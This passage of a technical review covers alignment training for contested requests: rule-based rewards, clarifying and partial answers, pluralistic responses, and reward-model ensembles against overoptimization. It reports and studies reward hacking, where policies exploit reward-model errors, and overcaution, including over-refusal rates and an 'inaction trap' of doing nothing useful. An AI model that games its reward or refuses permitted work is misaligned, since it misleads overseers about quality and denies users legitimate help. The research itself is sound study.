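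Lyu and Rahmani trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on 465 of the resulting pairs. The trained model refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones and 85.0% of 655 toxic requests. Lyu and Rahmani stress that these rates don't show that the method improved how the model handles either kind of request.

In a second test, the same Llama model read short descriptions of the rules and judged each response directly. These direct judgments reversed the rule-based preference on 93 of 443 pairs. Policies trained on them refused 45.6% of the harmless requests, compared with 40.5% for policies trained on the rule-based labels, and the two refused toxic requests at nearly equal rates. The comparison was exploratory and used pairs selected from the rule-based system's own data, so it doesn't show that rules are better in general.

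### Disputes over priority and strictness

Asking about each provision separately can reveal that raters have conflicting priorities, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. Suppose all five raters agree that response A answers the medical question but gives no referral, and that response B gives a referral but no answer. They can still split three to two on which is better, because they rank the two provisions differently. If answering has a weight of w and referring has a weight of 1 − w, A scores higher when w is above 0.5. At a beta of 0.1 with even starting odds, raising w from 0.45 to 0.55 increases the share of full answers from 27% to 73%.

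The raters' unanimous answers don't determine w. Fitting w to their overall preferences brings back the three-to-two vote, and Rule-Based Rewards fitted its weights to rankings that the policy had already fixed. Benchmarks can measure the trade-off, but a developer would still have to decide whether it was worthwhile. When Loye and colleagues removed the dimension for tool inputs, their safety score rose by 6.2 points and accuracy in using tools fell by 3.8.

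Judging each provision separately also doesn't resolve disputes over how strictly to apply one. The AI judges disagreed about the loan explanation under a single provision, so asking about that provision separately would produce the same split. More generally, judges can share a rubric and still give different scores. Anyone who writes a narrower question, such as whether the response recommends a professional, has already chosen one reading of the provision.

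That choice can be easy to miss in a formal system. Under Lyu and Rahmani's rules, any substantive answer to a request for steps on a sensitive topic counts as harmful compliance, even if it offers only a safe alternative. The solver finds no contradiction because none of the attributes distinguishes safe content from harmful content.

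## Training clarifying, hedged or balanced answers for contested requests

Sometimes neither of two disputed responses is a good one, and the developer does better to add a third than to look for a better way of counting the votes. The main candidates are a clarifying question, a partial answer that states its limits, and an answer that presents several reasonable views. The right one depends on why the raters disagree:

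| Source of the split | Third response | In the medical example |
|---|---|---|
| The request leaves out information | Clarifying question | Asks which prescribed drug the user takes |
| Risk rises with the level of detail | Partial answer with stated limits | Explains which kinds of drug interact with painkillers, but says it can't clear this combination |
| Raters' values differ | Several reasonable views | Sets out the case for deciding alone and the case for seeing a doctor first |

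A clarifying question is worth asking only if the reply would change the votes. Asking for the drug's name settles the dispute if all five raters would want a full answer for a drug that is harmless alongside the painkiller and a referral for one that is dangerous. If they would still split three to two after learning the name, the question only delays the dispute. Asking about a user's purpose is also less reliable, because someone with a harmful purpose can lie. A third response also won't fix a vague provision or correct raters who misread the task, and a developer who adds one too early may never notice either problem.

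### When clarifying wins the vote

Suppose the user hasn't named the drug, and five raters rank three responses. Two rank complying first, clarifying second and refusing last. Two rank them in the reverse order. The fifth ranks clarifying first, complying second and refusing last. Clarifying beats each of the other responses 3–2, but it would come last if the developer asked only for each rater's favorite.

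Small changes in the rankings reverse the result:

| Change to the rankings | Clarify against comply | Clarify against refuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3–2 | 3–2 | Clarifying beats both |
| The fifth rater puts complying first and clarifying second | 2–3 | 3–2 | Complying beats both |
| The two who favor complying put clarifying last | 3–2 | 1–4 | Each response loses to one other |
| Everyone except the fifth rater puts clarifying last | 1–4 | 1–4 | Complying beats both |

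Complying beats refusing 3–2 in every row, so a dataset with only those two responses looks the same in all four cases. No aggregation rule can show from that dataset that clarifying would have won the first case, because majority votes, soft labels and weights apply only to responses that have already been sampled.

Sampling the clarifying question once isn't always enough either. If the developer trains a Bradley-Terry model on the vote shares in the first row, clarifying scores 0.27 above complying and 0.54 above refusing. With a beta of 0.1 and a starting model that gives all three responses equally often, the trained policy asks the question 93% of the time. If the starting model asks it only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between complying and refusing, the trained policy asks it 22% of the time.

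### Getting third responses into the data

Clarifying questions are probably rare in ordinary samples. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognize ambiguity but seldom ask about it. If a model asks a clarifying question in 2% of its responses, a set of four samples will contain one only about 8% of the time.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar gap for values. The researchers drew sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 models. On average, 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasized economic and physical security. When they instead asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Preference data built this way from one model taught these values better than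 independent samples from 21 models.

The same approach should work for compliance, by prompting a model for a full answer, a clarifying question, a partial answer and a refusal. Someone still has to check the results. Chua and colleagues wanted an agreeing, a disagreeing and a balanced response to each of their Malaysian prompts, but the responses did not always match the intended stance.

### Labeling a question by the conversation that follows

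A rater who sees only the next message has a reason to mark down a question, because it hasn't helped anyone yet. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so often guess what the user meant. Their method judges a question by the answer it leads to:

1. Generate six clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same request.
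2. Simulate several users who each had a different answer in mind, and let each one reply to every question.
3. Generate a final answer for each user. A question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected, and the direct answer's score is the share it satisfies immediately.
4. Prefer the response with the higher score. If a question and the direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.

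Suppose three simulated users each mean something different by the same request. A direct answer that satisfies one user scores 0.33, while a clarifying question that leads to the right answer for two scores 0.67 and is preferred. If the request has only one reading and the model can answer it correctly, the direct answer and the question both score 1, and the tie-break trains the policy to answer directly.

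The researchers trained three small models with DPO and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. F1 here measures how well the model's answers match the set of answers that users expected:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma | Model turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 | 1 |
| Always asks, supervised training only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 | 2 |
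| Always asks, DPO with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 2 |
| Always asks, DPO with future-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 | 2 |
| Asks or answers, supervised training only | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 | 1.12–1.43 |
| Asks or answers, DPO with future-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 | 1.56–1.61 |

Among the models that always ask a clarifying question, future-turn labels beat an ordinary reward model, which scores only that question, by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The models learned what to ask better than when to ask. The Llama 2 version that could either ask or answer directly gave direct answers to 44% of the questions. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It did better at answering directly when a question was unambiguous and its answer would be right (61.9% against 55.4%).

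The simulated users may also have been too helpful. Each one knew the target answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained it word for word, other replies could still have hinted at it. Always asking a clarifying question raised Llama 2's F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions, which had only one expected answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models recall correct answers in general, but hints could also explain the gain. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train models to ask, also tells its simulated user the true intent. Real users may not be able to answer a clarifying question, for example if they don't remember the name of their prescription.

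*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found, in a human study on an image task, that training a model to clarify brought the results closer to the reference and cut the model's average token use from 5,563 to 2,698. The trained model asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and participants hedged and speculated less in their replies.

A developer could use future-turn labels for a specification by simulating users who take different drugs and having raters judge whether the final answers comply. Factual questions have expected answers, but raters judging compliance might disagree again at the end of the conversation. If they do, missing information wasn't the main source of the dispute.

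### Rewarding partial help within safety limits

OpenAI developed a method called safe-completions for requests whose danger depends on how detailed the answer is, and used it in GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that older training taught models to sort requests into safe and unsafe, which made the models sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full calculations for igniting a fireworks compound from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same numbers.

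Safe-completion training starts with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score is 1 for a response that complies with the policy and 0 for a serious violation, with values in between for minor ones. A response can earn helpfulness by doing the task or by offering useful alternatives. The first two columns of scores here are invented:

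| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Partial answer with stated limits | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The safety score measures how serious a violation is, not how many raters see one. A developer could instead use the share of raters who judge the response safe. With the same helpfulness scores and a partial answer that every rater judges safe, the full answer would win only if more than two thirds of the raters judged it safe. If only three of five did, the partial answer would win. Yuan and colleagues did not test this variant.

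One experiment compared two models that differed only in safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer than the other on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on the rest. Among safe responses, its helpfulness scores were slightly higher on benign and dual-use requests and more than one point higher, on a four-point scale, on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious requests comes from the scale, which gave a hard refusal 1 point and concrete alternatives 3.

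A human evaluation avoids that problem. Three to five reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The difference between GPT-5 Thinking and o3 was similar, but those models differ in many other ways.

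GPT-5 Thinking's mistakes were also less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. All these results come from OpenAI's own researchers, who did not report separate figures for prompts on which the reviewers disagreed. The results support giving partial answers to dual-use requests in general, which probably include many contested ones.

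### Rewarding several views

When raters' values differ, a model can describe the main positions instead of taking one. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) reward a response mainly for coverage and uniqueness. Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the response matches, with each match counted once. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives divided by the number listed. If a response lists four perspectives, two of them near-duplicates, and matches three of five references, its coverage is 0.6 and its uniqueness is 0.75.

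The references came from a dataset of social situations with machine-written, human-reviewed perspectives. After training, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average coverage score of 46.7. Before training, it scored 27.2 when a prompt explicitly asked for several perspectives. The reward doesn't measure whether a perspective outside the reference list is sensible, or whether the response gives each perspective suitable weight.

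Annotators can also disagree about which answer is more balanced. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), annotators chose which of two responses better reflected a pluralistic view for each of 100 moral scenarios. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.378, slightly below the 0.42 among the AI judges that applied OpenAI's Model Spec.

### AI judges prefer complete answers

Developers who use AI judges may train models not to give clarifying, hedged or balanced answers. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge responses to underspecified prompts. Responses that covered several readings of the prompt averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. The judge scored each response separately, so part of the difference could come from how well the responses were written.

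Eight of the 50 most divisive WildBench prompts were underspecified, and on six of these one of the tested models asked a question. The response that asked a question lost five of the six comparisons. If both responses were equally likely to win each time, it would still lose at least five of six about 11% of the time, and the result is compatible with a true loss rate anywhere between 36% and nearly 100%. The result is consistent with the difference in average scores but adds little evidence. It also doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, because we don't know which responses people would have preferred. The evidence on refusals is firmer, because the judge preferred the complying response in all 21 disputes over complying or refusing among the 50 prompts.

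Reward models and AI judges show a similar bias against partial answers. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated five response styles, from a flat refusal to full compliance. They liked partial compliance best after full compliance, and reacted less than half as negatively to it as to a flat refusal. The six reward models and AI judges in the study often ranked it last.

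A developer can reduce the bias against questions by showing judges the finished conversation, as future-turn labeling does. Before relying on any judge, it makes sense to have people compare a sample of full answers, questions and partial answers, and to check whether the judge agrees with them on each kind.

### Needless questions and a habit of hedging

People often manage without asking for clarification. In the building task studied in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), human builders rarely asked about ambiguous instructions such as "the same thing". They guessed instead, and in one case this led to a lot of extra work. So the value of a clarifying question depends on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause.

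*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds this trade-off into the reward, which is the answer's accuracy, from 0 to 100, minus a penalty for each question and each word. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask it when the penalty is 2 and answer directly when the penalty is 20. When the penalty is high per question and low per word, listing answers to several readings of the request may earn a higher reward. Both penalties are given in the prompt, so one policy can serve both a voice assistant and a medical chatbot.

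After training, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model asked fewer clarifying questions as the penalty for asking rose. On ambiguous-question data, it asked 55% of the time with no penalty and 18% with a penalty of 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was only told the penalties in a prompt, asked more often as they rose. Averaged over all penalties, the trained model asked on 40% of ambiguous questions and 26% of unambiguous ones. The best strategy in hindsight would have asked on 20% of the unambiguous ones, so not all of the model's requests for clarification there were unnecessary.

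When most requests are clear, asking needless questions on even a small share of them can annoy many users. Suppose 5% of requests need clarification, and the policy asks a clarifying question on 90% of those and on 10% of the rest. Then 68% of its questions are unnecessary.

The policy could also learn to hedge in general, especially if the training data contain third responses only where they win. To prevent this, a developer can include many clear requests for which a direct answer beats both a question and a hedged answer, and give ties to the direct answer. To check for the habit, the developer can measure how often the policy asks or hedges on unanimous items before and after training. Paired requests are a sharper test, because the policy should ask when the user omits the drug's name and answer when the same request includes it.

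Counting questions in longer conversations can also reveal the opposite failure. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compared the number of questions each policy asked with the number needed. A reinforcement learning method earned nearly as much average reward as supervised training. But when three questions were needed, it asked the right number before answering only 34% of the time, compared with 67% for supervised training.

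### Evasion and false balance

The partially compliant answers that people liked in Zheng and colleagues' study were deliberately vague and never stated that anything had been left out, which the researchers describe as creating an illusion of compliance. A user who received such an answer about drug interactions might conclude that the combination was safe. High satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a partial answer is acceptable, especially since participants preferred full compliance even when playing someone with a harmful purpose.

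Stating the answer's limits addresses most of this objection, though users may like the answer less. To measure evasion, a developer can ask readers what the response declined to provide and what they would do after reading it. If many can't name the omission, or would take the two drugs together, the answer has misled them. The developer can also check whether the partial answer contains anything useful that a referral alone would not.

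False balance arises when a model treats a factual question as a clash of values. A response to the parent who wanted a science curriculum without evolution would be inaccurate if it presented evolution as one of two equally supported theories, even if the parent's view is sincere. An answer should present several views only where the specification treats the question as open.

Coverage scores can't detect this error, because adding another view never lowers coverage. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that evaluators should also check validity, meaning whether people support a view or regard it as defensible, and should examine who chose the reference views. Popular support isn't enough for factual claims, which need expert review. A useful test would mix open questions of value with settled questions of fact that sound equally controversial, and measure how often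 the policy presents two sides for each type.

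## Using reward uncertainty to limit policy optimization

A clarifying or partial answer helps only on requests that the developer has recognized as contested. On other requests, training optimizes the policy for the reward model's scores, even when they are wrong. If the developer can estimate which scores are unreliable, training can rely less on those scores.

### Why optimization finds overestimated responses

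Suppose 16 responses to a request are equally good, and the reward model's scores contain random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The top-scoring response is overrated by about 0.88 on average, because choosing the highest score tends to choose a large positive error. With 100 responses, the average overrating is about 1.25.

Reinforcement learning makes the same kind of selection gradually. At a beta of 0.1, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its odds by about 148. The policy also begins to write kinds of responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where errors are likely to be larger. The result is reward hacking, or overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while real response quality stalls or falls.

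Reward models can score almost equally well on accuracy tests and still disagree about which output is best. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of these models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

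### Ignorance and disagreement

A reward can be uncertain because the reward model had too little training data on similar requests or because raters disagree. More data on similar requests reduces the first kind of uncertainty, but it only gives a more precise estimate of how much raters disagree. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) uses the standard terms epistemic uncertainty for the first kind and aleatoric uncertainty for ambiguity in the human data.

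Developers usually estimate ignorance with an ensemble, which is several reward models trained with different random seeds or data. If the models also predict a variance for each response, as some described earlier do, the total splits into two parts:

total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the predicted means

Suppose five models each predict a standard deviation of 2.4 for raters' opinions of the full medical answer, and their predicted means are 0.35, 0.55, 0.75, 0.95 and 1.15. The spread of opinion contributes 5.76 to the variance, and the differences among the models' means, which reflect ignorance, contribute 0.08. More votes would shrink the 0.08 but leave the 5.76 roughly unchanged. A clearer provision might reduce the spread of opinion, since Oesterling and colleagues traced some disagreement to misread instructions and vague wording.

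An ensemble of ordinary Bradley-Terry models can completely miss disagreement among raters. After training on thousands of votes on near-copies of the medical pair, every model could learn the same reward gap of 0.41. The ensemble would then show almost no uncertainty about a request that divides raters 60/40.

The two kinds of uncertainty should also be handled differently. Penalizing ignorance protects against errors that nobody wants the policy to exploit, while penalizing disagreement favors responses that few people strongly dislike, a value judgment that belongs in the specification. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards for both and reports almost no safety violations when annotations contain 10–30% random noise. Random noise contains no consistent minority view, so the test doesn't show how the discount treats conflicts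 over values.

### Penalties and worst-case rewards

The simplest penalty subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean:

penalized reward = μ − kσ

Suppose a full medical answer has a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.9, while a referral has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Without a penalty, the full answer has the higher reward. Subtracting k times the standard deviation, with k = 0.5, lowers the full answer's reward to 0.55 and the referral's to 0.60. The referral has the higher reward once k exceeds about 0.43.

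Other rules depend on the individual scores. Suppose four of five reward models give A 1.45 and the fifth gives it −0.8, while four give B 0.8 and the fifth gives it 0.3. These scores have exactly the means and standard deviations above. The last column shows how often a policy choosing between A and B would give A, with even starting odds and a beta of 0.1:

| Rule | A | B | Rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
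| Median | 1.45 | 0.80 | 99.8% |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.70 | 95% |
| Mean minus 0.5 standard deviations | 0.55 | 0.60 | 38% |
| Mean minus 0.5 times the variance | 0.60 | 0.68 | 30% |
| Worst case (lowest score) | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.002% |

The worst-case rule uses the lowest of the five reward models' scores, which is useful if that score reflects a real flaw and harmful if it is wrong. The variance penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the developer has to choose a new multiplier.

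Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula:

effective reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

The formula models an adversary that can shift probability toward low rewards but incurs a KL penalty, weighted by β, for doing so. The result approaches the mean reward as β grows and the worst-case reward as β approaches 0. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2β), which penalizes variance more when β is smaller.

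If this β is the same as the policy's, the penalty can be severe. When β is 0.1, the penalty is five times the variance, which gives A a reward of −3.05, far below the lowest score from any of the five models. The exact formula gives −0.64. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is too pessimistic when β is small, and that the two βs need not be equal. In the same paper, which is purely theoretical, they calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%, so a small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of the variance for any single response.

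Before applying any of these rules except the mean, a developer has to put the reward models on a common scale. One model might score responses A and B at 1.0 and 0.7, and another at 11.0 and 10.7. Both models predict the same preference, but the standard deviation of their scores is 5 for each response. Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding η(r_A + r_B)² to the training loss, where η is a small constant. This pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

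### A tighter KL penalty on uncertain prompts

A developer can leave the rewards alone and raise beta where they are uncertain:

β(x) = β₀ × (1 + c × u(x))

Here u(x) is the uncertainty for prompt x, β₀ is the usual beta, and c sets the strength of the adjustment. With a gap of 0.3 between the mean rewards of A and B, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the rate of full answers from 95% to 65%. Unlike a penalty on each response, raising beta can't make B's reward higher than A's.

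The policy stays closer to the starting model, which is a good default only if that model handles the request well. When training starts from the earlier cautious model, which refers users to a doctor 99% of the time, the trained policy gives a full answer 17% of the time at a beta of 0.1 and 2% at 0.5.

*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the KL penalty by the pretrained model's certainty and reports better results than the standard penalty on addition problems. *GuirlVG* (2025) increases the penalty in proportion to the reward. Neither adjusts the penalty for uncertainty about the reward, so the formula above remains largely untested.

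If u(x) comes from raters' votes, ties should be treated separately. Huang and colleagues leave them out of their agreement score because a tie usually reflects indifference or uncertainty rather than conflict. Counting ties as disagreement would limit policy optimization on requests where either response is fine.

### What ensembles have achieved

The first systematic study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), had encouraging results. It used a large reward model as the true standard and trained ensembles of five smaller ones on the large model's preferences. One version of the experiment flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

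They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. With the noisy labels, ensembles improved the final true reward by about 75% over single reward models. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimization, but the worst-case rule and the variance penalty did not.

In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Like other tests that use random noise, this one doesn't cover raters whose values differ.

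Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and concluded more cautiously that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. They measured how often the summary chosen as best from several beat one from the starting policy. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with one whose members did not. Plain averaging was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine the ensemble's rewards, and conservative rules were slightly better only for smaller models on the summary task.

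Every reward model in an ensemble also shared some errors. Policies trained for helpfulness began to write about half their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Policies trained on summary quality preferences produced summaries that were twice as long. All the reward models scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty based on their disagreement could not have prevented them. Ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data because all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

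Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that optimizing only the worst-case reward leads to mediocre performance everywhere. They optimize a weighted average of a best-guess reward and the worst-case reward, and report better results than standard training on most benchmarks. Their reward models share one base network and differ only in their output layers, which saves computing power but may make shared errors more likely, given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about shared pretraining.

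Newer work confirms that shared errors remain a problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned grade-school math from the combined verdicts of several AI evaluators. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but with long training it kept rising while accuracy fell. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a shared framework for comparing the uncertainty estimates of different reward models. It deliberately leaves out policy training, so it can't show which estimates lead to better policies.

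### Masking responses that divide the judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, take disputed responses out of the policy update instead of lowering their rewards. In their method, RaRE, two AI judges rate each response against a rubric. The policy learns through GRPO, which makes responses more likely if they score above the average for the same prompt and less likely if they score below it. The mask works in three steps:

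1. Measure disagreement as d = (highest rating − lowest rating) / (L − 1), where the rating scale runs from 1 to L.
2. If d exceeds a threshold τ, replace the response's reward with the average reward of the unmasked responses to that prompt.
3. Calculate each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose two judges rate three responses 4 and 4, 5 and 2, and 2 and 2. The disputed response averages 3.5, above the group average of 3.17, so ordinary training would make it more likely. Because its d of 0.75 exceeds τ = 0.30, the mask changes its reward to 3, the average of the other two responses. Its advantage is then 0, and it produces no gradient.

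The probability of a masked response can still change when training raises or lowers the probabilities of other responses. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty, so nothing else kept the policy near its starting model. If the judges disagree about every response to a prompt, there are no unmasked responses to average over, and the developer has to skip the prompt. This could often happen with borderline requests.

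RaRE also weights each judge by its confidence. From the probabilities a judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5, it calculates an expected rating and a weight of 1/(1 + variance). A judge that puts all its probability on 4 gets a weight of 1. A judge split evenly between 1 and 5 has an expected rating of 3 and a weight of 0.2. The weighted average of the two judges' ratings is 3.83, compared with 3.5 if they were weighted equally.

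### RaRE's results

Liu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and tested it on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, which scores health answers against written criteria. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers:

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
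| GPT-4o-mini (best single judge) | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with masking | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted with masking | 0.364 |

Masking added 0.040 for one pair of judges and 0.034 for the other. The full method's 95% confidence interval, 0.353 to 0.374, is above the intervals of all five single judges tested. The interval for the plain average with masking overlaps that of the best single judge.

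GPT-4o-mini was also one of the training judges, so Liu and colleagues had a model from another family, GLM-5.3-Flash, regrade the same answers. The full method still scored highest, at 0.355 compared with 0.332 for DeepSeek alone. The plain average with masking scored 0.322, below DeepSeek alone.

The results were sensitive to the threshold. For the Gemini and DeepSeek pair on a subset of 1,000 prompts, they were:

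| Threshold τ | Responses masked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a threshold of 0.30 removes the serious disputes without losing too much training data. But some of the variation between thresholds is probably due to chance. These judges gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 should both mask any response with ratings at least three points apart, but the two runs differ by 0.029, more than the 0.016 gain from masking on this subset. It is also hard to see why masking 2% of responses would hurt when masking 5% helps. The confidence intervals account for the sample of test prompts but not for differences between training runs.

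For science questions, the best threshold was 0.40, which masked 24% of responses. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the full method averaged 41.2% over five training runs, compared with 40.6% for the best single judge. The difference was not statistically significant.

The ablations suggest that masking and confidence weighting work best together. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, masking whole-number ratings scored 0.295, below either judge alone. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and the second judge was used only for masking, the score rose from 0.339 to 0.342. On the 1,000-prompt subset, replacing the variance-based confidence weight with the probability of the judge's most likely rating reduced the score from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266.

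### Strictness rather than ambiguity

Liu and colleagues also examined why the judges disagreed, using additional runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. In one case, the rubric required a statement that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, but the response argued that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. In another case, the response chose the right hormone but left out a required term, and the ratings were 4.00 and 2.63.

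The requirements were explicit in both cases, so the disagreement was about how strictly to enforce them. The mask removed 25.35% of the 25,600 responses from four two-judge runs. GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.61% of the removed responses higher than the other judge did.

If one judge always rates responses 1.5 points higher than the other on a five-point scale, the two rank every response identically, yet a disagreement threshold of 0.30 masks all the responses. A developer could avoid this by subtracting each judge's average rating for the prompt before measuring disagreement. The remaining differences would be stronger evidence that the judges disagree about which response is better. Liu and colleagues did not test this change.

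Masking can also discard a correct warning. In the bone-marrow case, DeepSeek flagged a clear violation, but the mask would keep the policy from learning from it. Liu and colleagues warn that this could happen when only one judge flags a safety problem. For a behavior specification, it would be safer to have a person review such cases, or to exempt serious violations from the mask.

Ensembling didn't correct every weakness, either. On HealthBench's emergency prompts, all seven trained policies in a detailed breakdown scored below the untrained model, including the two that used masking. HealthBench also measures answer quality, not whether masking helps a policy decide when to comply with a borderline request, so RaRE is only indirect evidence about contested compliance labels.

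### Drift toward refusals and bland answers

An uncertainty penalty, like the low quantiles described earlier, can favor refusals, which may be among the most predictable responses because they resemble one another. If the earlier example also included a bare refusal, C, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05, C would score higher than the full answer when k exceeds 0.82, but higher than the referral only when k exceeds 2.67. Whether a moderate penalty leads to refusals therefore depends partly on whether the policy also produces useful, low-risk alternatives.

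Siththaranjan and colleagues tested risk-averse scoring on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. They trained reward models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences and measured how often each model preferred the harmful response. For a classifier over rating levels, risk-averse scoring cut this rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%. For a mean-variance model, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.4%. An ordinary reward model trained on the same mixture preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time, with an accuracy of 68.2%.

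These results suggest that caution need not reduce helpfulness much on ordinary requests. But they describe reward models rather than trained policies, and accuracy on helpfulness comparisons doesn't measure how often a policy would refuse a reasonable borderline request.

Eisenstein and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of blandness. When they trained summarization models for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because vague summaries make fewer claims that could be wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded this change. Blandness can therefore arise without an uncertainty penalty, and measuring the ensemble's disagreement won't detect it.

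The natural way to balance an uncertainty penalty is to reward helpfulness as well. *RLVP* (2026) describes an "inaction trap", in which a policy trained only on penalties avoids violations by doing nothing useful, and task success falls to zero in every run. Those penalties were for rule violations, but uncertainty penalties probably carry the same risk. The safe-completion reward that Yuan and colleagues used, described earlier, already includes helpfulness. A developer could apply the uncertainty penalty only to the safety score, so that doubts about safety lower the reward without making an empty answer look helpful.

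None of these studies reports how refusal rates change as the penalty grows. To find out, a developer could train policies at several values of k and compare how often they refuse requests that a large panel agrees they should answer. Checking the answers' length and number of specific facts would reveal vagueness that a refusal count misses.
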